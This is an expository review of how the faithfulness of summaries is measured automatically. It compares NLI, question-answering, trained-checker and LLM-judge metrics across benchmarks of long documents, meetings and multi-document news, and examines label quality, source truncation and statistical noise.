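# Measuring the faithfulness of summaries of long documents, meetings and multiple sources

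## What faithfulness metrics do and how they are checked

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to turn one or more texts, called the source, into a shorter text. A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and faithfulness is the degree to which this holds. Many papers call the same property factual consistency. A person can judge it by reading the summary alongside its source, but this is slow when the source is a government report or the transcript of a long meeting. Researchers have therefore built metrics that automatically compare a summary with its source and return a score. These metrics are reference-free, meaning that they don't need a human-written summary to compare against.

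### Faithful and true

A summary can be faithful but false if its source is wrong, and it can also be true but unfaithful, which causes most of the problems. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied summaries of BBC news articles. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary saying "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election" would be true but unfaithful, because the article never gives the year of the election.

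Papers disagree on whether a metric should penalise a correct detail that is missing from the source, such as the year. Maynez and colleagues accept outside knowledge when it is correct and improves the summary. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics, counts only what the source supports, because a verdict about the world depends on what the person judging happens to know. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, also count such a summary as an error, calling it "accurate but inconsistent". They could justify this in practice because over 90% of the unsupported content from the best system in the BBC data was wrong, so penalising the true additions along with the false ones made little difference. That finding is about models from 2020, and the justification may no longer hold for current models, which have far more background knowledge.

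The invented year is an extrinsic error because it adds information absent from the source. An intrinsic error distorts information that is in the source. For example, one system in the same study wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentions Khan only as a candidate and names Boris Johnson as the mayor. Researchers still sort errors this way, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses ChatGPT to do so. The line between the two types is not sharp, though. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) mapped two datasets of annotations for the same summaries onto one list of error types. The mix of errors looked very different in the two datasets, so counts of error types from different datasets are hard to compare.

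### One sentence through four kinds of metric

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, give a toy example small enough to follow by hand. The source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." Four of its five words also occur in the source, so a metric that counts shared words would let it through. (Is the error extrinsic or intrinsic? The Bucks come from outside the source, but the sentence also contradicts the source about who lost. An annotator who must tick one box could defend either.)

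A **natural language inference** (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. SummaC, a metric from Laban and colleagues, runs such a model on every pair of source sentence and summary sentence. In the toy example, the source sentence about the Rockets gets 0.90 for contradiction and 0.03 for entailment, while the one about the fans gets 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for entailment. The simple version of SummaC keeps only the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, here 0.08. That score is rightly low, but it comes from a sentence about the fans' mood rather than the result of the game, and the metric ignores the strong contradiction. When Laban and colleagues included the contradiction score, their results changed by a point or less.

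For a longer summary, SummaC averages the scores of the summary sentences. In one of the paper's examples, three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the summary gets 0.67. SummaC splits the texts into sentences because an NLI model can miss an unsupported sentence when given the texts whole. When Laban and colleagues gave an NLI model the whole document and summary from this example, it returned 0.91 for entailment despite the unsupported third sentence. NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of scores for each summary sentence.

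**Question answering.** QAFactEval also takes the source and the summary, but compares them using questions. It picks a noun phrase from the summary ("the Bucks"), and one model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer ("Who did the Knicks beat?"). A second model answers the question from the source ("the Rockets"). A third compares the two answers, whose overlap is 0.20 in the toy example. If the source contains no answer, the question scores zero. The metric discards questions that cannot be answered from the summary, since those are usually badly formed, and returns the average score over the rest. A low score usefully comes with a readable reason, but each of the models involved can fail.

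**Trained checkers** are single models trained specifically to decide whether a text supports a claim. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes one called AlignScore, which was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including NLI and question answering. It cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), scores each summary sentence against each chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages over sentences. Both sentences about the Knicks fit in one chunk, so the model would get the game and the fans together and return a single probability of agreement. These probabilities can be brittle. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a correct claim, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02, but misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" barely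 changed it.

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker that takes a document and one sentence and returns a number between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as supported if the number is above 0.5. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the two sentences produces a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. The training set combines 14,000 examples made in this and a related way with 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. On ten datasets of human labels, MiniCheck scored 74.7%, where chance is 50%. AlignScore scored 70.4%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much as MiniCheck.

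**LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to judge whether the source supports the summary. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, tried three formats: a yes-or-no verdict, a ranking of several summaries and a rating on a scale. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge is prompted to split a text into claims and check each one, and the score is the share of claims that are supported. The Knicks sentence makes one unsupported claim, so it should score 0. Such prompts need careful wording. The *HalluScan* prompt includes an instruction to check claims against the context "and general knowledge", which could let Goldsmith's "2016" pass.

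Recent judges can agree closely with people. In *DocScope* (2026), models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched human labels of factual consistency with a Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, the material came from a test of long-document understanding and included no summary benchmark. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* that judges' own knowledge biases them, most strongly on content that is true but absent from the source.

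### Checking a metric against human labels

Meta-evaluation means testing the metric itself. Researchers run the metric on summaries that people have already labelled and compare its scores with the labels. Much of the earlier work compared average scores to see whether the metric ranks summarisation systems in the same order as people do. *TRUE* objects that such correlations do not show whether a metric can catch a single bad summary, which a user who wants to filter summaries needs to know. Two other measures address this, and six invented summaries are enough to show how they work.

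| Summary | Human label | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | faithful | 0.95 |
| B | faithful | 0.90 |
| C | faithful | 0.80 |
| D | faithful | 0.55 |
| E | unfaithful | 0.70 |
| F | unfaithful | 0.60 |

ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) explains it more plainly as the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. In the example, four faithful summaries (A to D) and two unfaithful ones (E and F) make eight such pairs. A, B and C each score above both E and F, while D scores below both, so the faithful summary scores higher in six of the eight pairs and the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and papers often multiply the value by 100.

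Balanced accuracy needs a threshold to decide which summaries pass and which are flagged. It averages the share of faithful summaries that the metric passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. With the threshold at 0.5, all six summaries pass. The metric gets 4 of 4 faithful summaries right and 0 of 2 unfaithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be 67%, which is why researchers prefer balanced accuracy when one label is much more common. Raising the threshold to 0.75 changes the shares to 3 of 4 and 2 of 2, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, but doesn't change the scores or the ROC-AUC.

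The same thing happens with real metrics. Opitz tested eleven of them, setting each one's threshold on other datasets, as a user without labels would have to do. On SummEval, a set of labelled news summaries, one version of BERTScore, a metric of text similarity, had a respectable ROC-AUC of 77.2 but an accuracy of only 21.3%. About 82% of those summaries are faithful, so the threshold must have led it to reject nearly all of them. The metric with the best average ROC-AUC across datasets came second on accuracy. ROC-AUC is adequate for choosing a metric to sort summaries so that people read the worst ones first, but blocking bad summaries requires a threshold and evidence that it works on the user's own material.

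When people rate summaries instead of giving yes-or-no labels, researchers often report Kendall's tau, which is based on how people and the metric order each pair of summaries. If there are no ties, tau is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, with 0 for no relation. For example, if people rate three summaries 5, 4 and 2, and the metric gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3. Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, and variants of the formula correct for them.

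Correlations like these underlie a common claim about which metrics are best. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) conclude that LLM evaluators commonly agree best with human judgment. Their category covers almost any metric built on a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, including NLI classifiers. Their conclusion is therefore weaker evidence for prompted judges in particular than it sounds.

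### AggreFact, the usual test

Much of what researchers know about these metrics comes from AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues built by pooling nine datasets of human labels. All its summaries come from two collections of English-language news, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) measured the lengths of the sources and summaries in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*. In the XSum part, sources average about 361 tokens and summaries are one sentence long. In the CNN/DailyMail part, sources average about 519 tokens and summaries 2.7 sentences.

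Even in this narrow setting, the metrics' accuracy varies more than their headline numbers suggest. Tang and colleagues grouped summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% on summaries from the oldest systems, which made crude errors such as repetition, but only 61.6% on summaries from the best fine-tuned models of the time. Every metric in the study also needed a higher threshold on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, where summaries reword the source more freely and score lower even when they are faithful. The labels are not fully reliable either. The team found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and resolved the disagreements by hand.

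*FIZZ* (2024) compares metrics on AggreFact's summaries from newer models, with one threshold per metric. Average balanced accuracy is 66.1% for AlignScore, 65.9% for QAFactEval, 63.0% for the trained version of SummaC, and 59.5% for a plain yes-or-no prompt to the ChatGPT of 2023. QAFactEval does better than AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail (67.8% against 62.5%), but AlignScore does better on XSum (69.6% against 63.9%). The choice of metric therefore depends on the kind of story, even within short news. AggreFact has no summaries written by large language models, and its creators asked for tests outside news.

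The design of the metrics can also make summaries of longer sources harder to judge. The documents in MiniCheck's synthetic training data average fewer than 200 words. AlignScore would split a 5,000-token paper into about 15 chunks and give each summary sentence its highest score from any single chunk, even if the evidence for that sentence is spread across three. Zhang and colleagues found considerably lower ROC-AUC on DiverSumm, their benchmark of papers, reports, meetings and multi-document news. Anyone choosing a metric for such material therefore needs to know whether a metric that ranks AggreFact's summaries well also works on a 5,000-token paper, a meeting transcript or a set of ten articles.

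## Benchmarks that pool several summarisation tasks, and how metrics score on them

Human labels for summaries of long texts are expensive to collect, so researchers who wanted to test metrics on more than short news started by reusing labels that other teams had gathered for other purposes. The resulting benchmarks are useful, but their parts differ in who wrote the summaries, how people rated them and how much of the source text remains, so scores on different parts are hard to compare.

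### Where the labels came from

Zhang and colleagues took the 563 summaries in DiverSumm from three earlier studies. More than half come from *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), which tested summarisers on scientific papers from arXiv and on GovReport, a collection of reports by US government research agencies. Three annotators judged each sentence of 204 summaries from each collection. Twelve model variants summarised each document, so each set of 204 covers only 17 documents. The annotators agreed on 84% of their judgments, with a kappa of 0.52.

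Another 180 summaries come from *UniSumm and SummZoo* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which tested a summariser that learns a new task from a handful of examples. Half summarise sets of news articles from the MultiNews collection, and half summarise meetings from QMSum, each in answer to a query about the meeting. A final 90 summaries, of chemistry papers (ChemSumm), come from a 2023 study by Griffin Adams and colleagues.

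Wan, Vig and colleagues built LongFormFact in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024). It keeps all five parts of DiverSumm and adds medical papers from PubMed, short stories from SQuALITY, and the similarly named DiverseSumm, which has ten partly conflicting articles on each news story. LongFormFact has 1,020 summaries in total. The lengths in the table are averages.

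| Dataset | Source | Labelled summaries | Words per source | Words (sentences) per summary | Summarising models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | news articles on one story | 90 | 767 | 175 (7.1) | GPT-3.5, UniSumm, PEGASUS |
| QMSum | meeting transcript | 90 | 1,253 | 69 (3.0) | GPT-3.5, UniSumm, PEGASUS |
| GovReport | government report | 147 | 2,353 | 449 (14.5) | PEGASUS, BART |
| arXiv | scientific paper | 146 | 4,806 | 165 (6.4) | PEGASUS, BART |
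| ChemSumm | chemistry paper | 90 | 5,975 | 198 (7.2) | LongT5, PRIMERA |
| PubMed | medical paper | 40 | 3,299 | 195 (10.4) | BART, BART-DPR |
| SQuALITY | short story | 40 | 5,946 | 388 (18.9) | BART, BART-DPR |
| DiverseSumm | ten news articles | 377 | 7,644 | 203 (7.6) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna, LongChat |

These lengths are Wan and colleagues' counts. For the five parts of DiverSumm, they are 9% to 30% higher than Zhang and colleagues' counts, so the lengths are approximate. By either count, MultiNews and QMSum are below the 2,000 tokens that Wan and colleagues give as the usual minimum for long-form summarisation.

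The models that wrote the summaries are old. Only DiverseSumm consists entirely of text by large language models, the strongest of which is GPT-4. The summaries in GovReport, arXiv, ChemSumm, PubMed and SQuALITY all come from smaller models trained for summarisation, which few people would use today.

### Turning ratings into labels

Annotators rated each QMSum and MultiNews summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source. Zhang and colleagues count a summary as faithful only if it scored 5, so a summary that scored 4, perhaps because of one debatable word, gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. Wan and colleagues treat rating scales the same way.

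ChemSumm, arXiv and GovReport instead have scores between 0 and 1, and a summary counts as faithful if most of its annotators gave it a 1. For arXiv and GovReport, an annotator's score is the share of the summary's sentences they found consistent, so a 1 means they found every sentence consistent.

Requiring every sentence to be right is a much stricter test for a long summary than for a short one. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a three-sentence summary has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of being completely right. For a fifteen-sentence summary, the typical length in GovReport, the chance is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Two summarisers with the same error rate per sentence would therefore score very differently if one wrote much longer summaries.

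Zhang and colleagues also removed arXiv and GovReport examples whose sentence labels did not match the label of the whole summary, which presumably explains why only 146 and 147 of the original 204 remain. They could not do this for QMSum, MultiNews and ChemSumm, which have no sentence labels. The arXiv and GovReport labels are therefore probably the most reliable in DiverSumm, and metrics also do best on these two parts.

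### Shortened sources

The QMSum sources in DiverSumm are about 1,140 tokens long, which is only a few minutes of talk, although QMSum is meant to test metrics on meetings. They are short because Chen and colleagues gave their models the query and the "gold span", the stretches of transcript already marked as relevant to it. With this input, the QMSum test set averages 1,310 tokens, close to the DiverSumm figure. These summaries therefore don't test whether a metric can find the evidence in a long transcript.

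The MultiNews sources in DiverSumm also look too short. They average 669 tokens, compared with 2,103 for the full test set according to Chen and colleagues. Wan and colleagues count 3.4 articles and 767 words per source in the labelled examples, or roughly 225 words per article. For a separate experiment they drew new MultiNews examples with five articles each and nearly 1,000 words per article. Either someone cut the labelled articles or the sample happens to contain very short ones. A cut would be a serious problem if the annotators read more text than the metric receives, because they would have accepted statements for which the metric has no evidence.

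DiverSumm's GovReport documents may also have been cut. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used 25 GovReport documents averaging 6,264 words, and even the shortest, at 2,429 words, is longer than the average GovReport document in DiverSumm. DiverSumm has only 17 of these documents and may have drawn short ones by chance, but a cut seems more likely. The arXiv papers look intact, averaging 4,407 tokens against 4,938 in the full test set. So of DiverSumm's five parts, only arXiv and ChemSumm clearly test a metric on sources of several thousand words.

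### Scores by task

The table gives ROC-AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. The upper five rows are Zhang and colleagues' original results. The lower five are reruns from *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025), which set aside a fifth of DiverSumm for tuning and tested on the rest. The CNN/DailyMail scores in the lower rows cover only summaries from the newer systems in AggreFact, so they are not comparable with those in the upper rows.

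| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | GovReport | arXiv | ChemSumm | MultiNews | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on the whole source | 64 | 79 | 63 | 50 | 45 | 37 |
| SummaC, simple version | 75 | 79 | 69 | 54 | 50 | 48 |
| SummaC, trained version | 72 | 65 | 61 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| SentLI | 76 | 80 | 64 | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| InFusE | 76 | 80 | 71 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| InFusE, rerun | 73 | 84 | 68 | 58 | 54 | 40 |
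| AlignScore | 70 | 87 | 77 | 61 | 47 | 56 |
| MiniCheck, sentence by sentence | 71 | 83 | 79 | 60 | 58 | 61 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 71 | 83 | 75 | 63 | 55 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 87 | 68 | 62 | 51 | 70 |

SentLI and InFusE are NLI metrics that first select sentences from the source as evidence. SentLI selects a fixed number of sentences, while InFusE selects a variable number. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is a larger, seven-billion-parameter successor to the MiniCheck checker.

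InFusE's score of 76 on CNN/DailyMail understates how well it does on short news. The score is a mean over seven datasets, and on one of them InFusE scores only 20.83. All the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for that dataset are multiples of 1/24, so it probably has only 24 pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful summary (for example, from four summaries of one kind and six of the other). Without that dataset, the mean rises to 85, and the drop from short news to QMSum is more than 30 points.

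The best metrics have nearly the same average score across the five parts of DiverSumm: 68.4 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, 68.0 for sentence-by-sentence MiniCheck, 67.5 for GPT-4o and 65.8 for AlignScore. But their order changes from task to task, so the average is a poor guide for someone who has only one kind of document. GPT-4o leads by a wide margin on QMSum and is unremarkable on arXiv. Zhong and Litman also had legal experts label 50 summaries of Canadian court opinions, on which AlignScore reached 74, GPT-4o 68 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B only 56.

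As on short news, a good AUC does not guarantee usable verdicts. On GovReport, Wan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 61.6% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B in its standard form, although both models rank these summaries well. The likely cause is averaging over sentences. If one sentence out of fifteen is wrong, the average score is 0.93, which passes any threshold near 0.5, while the human label is "unfaithful".

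### How much of this is noise

Ninety summaries are not many. If a metric has no skill, its scores put the faithful and unfaithful summaries in random order, and the standard error of its AUC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12 · m · n))

where m is the number of faithful summaries and n the number of unfaithful ones. With 45 of each, this is √(91 / 24,300) = 0.061, or about 6 points on the scale of the table. A metric that guesses would land between 38 and 62 in about 95% of such tests. Uneven classes make things worse: with 80 faithful and 10 unfaithful summaries, the standard error is almost 10 points.

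InFusE's original scores on QMSum, MultiNews and ChemSumm (52, 53 and 54) are compatible with guessing, so their order is not meaningful. The reruns used about 72 summaries for each of these tasks, which gives a standard error of nearly 7 points even with balanced classes. GPT-4o's score of 70 on QMSum is about three standard errors above chance and probably reflects better-than-chance performance. On MultiNews, neither its score of 51 nor Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 55 can be distinguished from chance.

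The gaps between the easiest and hardest tasks are too large to be noise. With 147 summaries, an AUC of 80 has a standard error of a little under 4 points if the classes are balanced. InFusE scores 27 points higher on GovReport than on MultiNews, which is almost four times the standard error of the difference. These calculations treat summaries as independent, but twelve summaries of the same report share its difficulties, so the real uncertainty on GovReport and arXiv is probably larger.

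InFusE's score on QMSum fell from 52 to 40. Dropping a random fifth of the summaries should move the score by about half its standard error, or 3 points, but it moved by more than 12. The code or settings must have differed between the two papers, so baselines copied from a published table may not be comparable with new results.

Zhang and colleagues' significance tests make small differences look far more certain than they are. They drew 70% of the test summaries at random, computed both metrics' scores, repeated this 100 times and ran a paired t-test. A t-test assumes that the 100 results are independent, but any two draws share on average 70% of their summaries.

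Suppose the difference between two metrics has a true standard error of 6 points. If each draw is without replacement, the differences scatter around the full-sample value with a standard deviation of about 6 × √(1/0.7 − 1) = 3.9 points. With 100 draws, the t-test divides this by √100 and gets a standard error of 0.39, which is fifteen times too small. A difference of one point then gives a t-value of 2.5 and counts as significant. With 10,000 draws from the same labelled summaries, a difference of a tenth of a point would be enough.

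Zhong and Litman use a paired bootstrap instead. It draws samples with replacement and estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary across them, so drawing more samples does not shrink the uncertainty. For arXiv and GovReport, it would be even better to draw whole documents, with all their summaries, than single summaries.

### Why some tasks are so much harder

The obvious explanation is length, and it fails. GovReport's sources are three times as long as those of MultiNews, yet almost every metric ranks GovReport well and MultiNews near chance. Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) between source length and InFusE's AUC is only −0.18 over the five tasks and the two news collections in AggreFact. The additions in LongFormFact point the same way. GPT-4o, given the whole source, had a balanced accuracy of 77% on SQuALITY's stories of almost 6,000 words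 and 52% on MultiNews. (SQuALITY has only 40 summaries, so its figure is rough.)

Extractiveness, the extent to which a summary copies its source, shows no clear relationship with metric scores either, even though copied text is easy to match. One measure is density, roughly the length of the copied passage to which an average summary word belongs. GovReport has a high density of 12.8 and high scores, but the most extractive collection is MultiNews, at 14.2, and the least extractive is XSum, at 1.0, where InFusE reaches 73. The rank correlation between density and AUC is 0.07, though with seven data points neither correlation could prove much. Copying can even mislead a metric. When Zhang and colleagues looked at errors that InFusE had scored close to 1, most of the sentences were near-copies of the source with a few words changed or moved.

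Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on ChemSumm and QMSum to unfamiliar vocabulary and genre. That explanation seems too simple for ChemSumm, since arXiv papers are also full of technical terms and AlignScore gets 77 on them. GPT-4o got its best result in LongFormFact, 80%, on PubMed's medical papers. Chemistry may be different in some way, perhaps because of its formulas and compound names, but no one has tested this.

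The case for blaming the metrics is stronger on QMSum. InFusE scores 40 to 52 there, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 65 and GPT-4o 70. This order is consistent with their training, since NLI models are trained mostly on written prose, while large language models have also been trained on plenty of dialogue. GPT-4o's score also shows that the QMSum labels contain a signal that metrics can detect, so the smaller metrics' failure is mostly due to their own limitations. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

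Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on MultiNews to redundancy. Several articles report the same facts, so a metric that selects a fixed number of sentences may fill its selection with repetitions and miss other evidence. This is a plausible problem for SentLI, but it should not affect a model that is given every article, yet GPT-4o scores 51 and NLI on the whole source scores 45.

This leaves the labels and the summarisers. The rule that only 5 out of 5 counts as faithful may well put many nearly perfect summaries in the wrong class. How many would it take? If a share e of the labels is wrong at random in both classes, and the classes are balanced, a metric with a true AUC of A will appear to have an AUC of

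0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

A metric that would score 80 against correct labels would score 68 if a fifth of the labels were wrong, and 53 if 45% were wrong. Even a score of 62, which allows for sampling error, would require 30% of the labels to be wrong. That error rate is high, but conceivable when the difference between a 4 and a 5 decides the label.

SummEval, one of the news datasets in AggreFact, uses the same five-point scale and the same rule, yet InFusE scores 89 on it, so the rule alone does not ruin a dataset. But SummEval's summaries come from older systems that make cruder errors, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote some of those in QMSum and MultiNews. A strict cut-off probably does more harm when most summaries are good and the ratings cluster at 4 and 5.

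The data cannot separate these causes, because QMSum and MultiNews share a research team, a rating scale and a set of summarisers, and differ from GovReport and arXiv in all three. The summarisers may also make GovReport and arXiv artificially easy. If some of the twelve model variants are much worse than others, a metric can get a high AUC by distinguishing bad models from good ones, even if it cannot distinguish a good model's faithful summaries from its unfaithful ones. Computing the AUC separately for each summariser would show whether this happens, without new labels.

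The only real fix for MultiNews is to relabel it. Among the existing metrics that Zhong and Litman reran, the best score on it is 61, from LongDocFACTScore, a metric for scientific papers, and even that is within the range of chance. The benchmark therefore can't show which of these metrics is better. It may be very hard or it may be broken, and until someone relabels it I would give no weight to a metric's MultiNews score, high or low.

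### Short texts by newer models

Metrics can perform poorly simply because the summaries come from newer models, even when the sources are short. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries of 66 passages, written by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The passages come from a larger collection in which half have between 106 and 380 words. The best detector was a prompted GPT-4-Turbo, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o reached 56.3%, the best version of MiniCheck 55.0% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44.9%.

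Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard items, so these figures are not the error rates to expect in ordinary use. They ran five popular detectors on a large pool of summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. This selection pushes scores towards 50% almost by construction. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it is either 60% or 40%, depending on which side is right.

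MiniCheck was not one of the five checkers used to select the items, but it did no better, so the items are hard for checkers in general and not only for those five. All of these checkers could still do well on the summaries that FaithBench left out.

The labels also differ from those of the other benchmarks. Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination, marked each suspicious passage as unwanted, questionable or benign. "Benign" means that the source does not support the statement, but a reader would accept it because world knowledge, common sense or logic does. Bao and colleagues count benign additions as acceptable when they score detectors. A strict checker that flags Zac Goldsmith's "2016" would therefore be scored as wrong on this benchmark, though the same flag would be correct on AggreFact.

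Counting questionable and benign hallucinations as well as unwanted ones affects some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of these difficult summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When all three kinds count, its rate is 84%, and seven models do at least as well. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for clear cases but 0.58 when they also had to pick out the questionable ones. In the first round, before they discussed their labels, agreement was as low as 0 for some batches.

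### One labelling scheme for many kinds of text

Lee and colleagues labelled all of UniSumEval themselves with a single procedure, which avoids the main weakness of pooled benchmarks. They took 200 texts from each of nine collections, including how-to articles, news, government reports, science fiction, interviews and meetings, and had nine models summarise every text. They used Claude 2.1 to check the summaries for errors and kept 25 texts per collection for which at least one summary seemed to contain one. This gave 2,025 summaries of sources between 21 and 10,462 words long.

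Three crowd workers judged each of the 8,133 summary sentences. To spare them from reading whole reports, the interface highlighted the 30% of source sentences most similar to the summary sentence. It also showed Claude's verdict and a one-sentence reason for it. In a comparison of set-ups, agreement between workers was 0.28 with the highlighting alone, 0.55 with the verdict, and 0.63 with the verdict and the reason.

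Higher agreement is an improvement only if the workers agree on the truth and not just with Claude. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two experts relabel 624 sentences from UniSumEval. Measured against the experts' labels, the original labels had a balanced accuracy of only 80%, and 95% of the wrong labels matched Claude's verdict. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, had thought this was not a problem because the workers rejected 19% of the errors that Claude flagged.

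In their own benchmark, MSumBench, they try to prevent this by showing workers a debate. One copy of Llama 3.1 argues that a sentence is faithful, a second argues that it isn't, and a third reviews both arguments and proposes a label. Each side must cite numbered sentences from the source. Labels made this way had a balanced accuracy of 93% in the same kind of expert check. Agreement between workers was 0.58, slightly lower than in UniSumEval. This difference is consistent with the idea that part of UniSumEval's agreement came from copying.

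MSumBench has 25 documents from each of six collections that UniSumEval also uses. Eight models wrote 1,200 summaries in English, and seven of them wrote 1,050 in Chinese from translated sources. Annotators judged the Chinese summaries in English translation, so translation errors may have affected those labels.

UniSumEval and MSumBench both report Pearson correlations between metric scores and the share of faithful sentences in each summary. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. G-Eval prompts a language model to rate a summary as a whole. UniSumEval ran it on GPT-4-Turbo, and MSumBench ran it on GPT-4o.

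| Domain | AlignScore, UniSumEval | AlignScore, MSumBench | MiniCheck, UniSumEval | MiniCheck, MSumBench | G-Eval, UniSumEval | G-Eval, MSumBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Government reports | 0.17 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Medical papers | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| Booking dialogues | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
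| Interviews | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Meetings | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The results in *UniSumEval* suggest that trained checkers are nearly useless on text by language models and that a prompted judge is far better. On MSumBench, however, AlignScore, a trained checker, beats G-Eval, a prompted judge, in four of six domains. Both benchmarks use the same collections, so the difference must come from the labels or the summaries.

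Two features of UniSumEval probably affect how metrics score on it. Its labels lean towards the verdicts of a language model, which favours metrics that are language models themselves. Also, on average 91% of the sentences in a summary are faithful, and 97% for GPT-4-Turbo, which leaves little variation for a metric to correlate with.

MSumBench has the opposite problem. One of its eight summarisers is mT5, an older multilingual model, and only 12% of its English sentences are faithful, compared with 78% to 89% for the other seven models. The gap is wider on government reports, with 2% for mT5 and 83% to 93% for the rest. Suppose the other models' summaries vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points. A metric that only detected whether mT5 wrote a summary would then have a correlation of over 0.8 on these reports, higher than any metric in the table. The correlations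 on MSumBench are therefore weak evidence of how well a metric separates a good model's better summaries from its worse ones. Recomputing them without mT5 would be easy and should come before any claim that trained checkers have caught up.

Min and colleagues also tested four language models as judges of faithfulness. Across all English summaries, the open model Qwen2.5-72B did best, with a correlation of 0.67, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.61. For Chinese summaries, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. They also report that FineSurE, a prompt that checks a summary sentence by sentence, is the best metric in four of the six English domains. That result needs checking, because the paper also gives the same six correlations, in a different order, as FineSurE's results for Chinese.

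Neither benchmark fills the gap that QMSum leaves for meetings, because their meeting sources are even shorter than QMSum's excerpts, averaging 978 words in UniSumEval and 547 in MSumBench. MSumBench has the most recent summaries of all these benchmarks, but they come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models of late 2026 are likely to make fewer and subtler errors, so a metric's score on any of these datasets probably overestimates the share of those errors it would catch.

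## Finding the evidence in a long source

NLI models are trained on short texts. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured five common training sets and found that the average premise length ranged from 17 to 80 tokens. The sources in DiverSumm average 2,566 tokens. A metric that uses such a model therefore has to choose which part of the source to give it. If that part leaves out the text that supports a faithful sentence, the sentence can get a low score, as if it were a hallucination.

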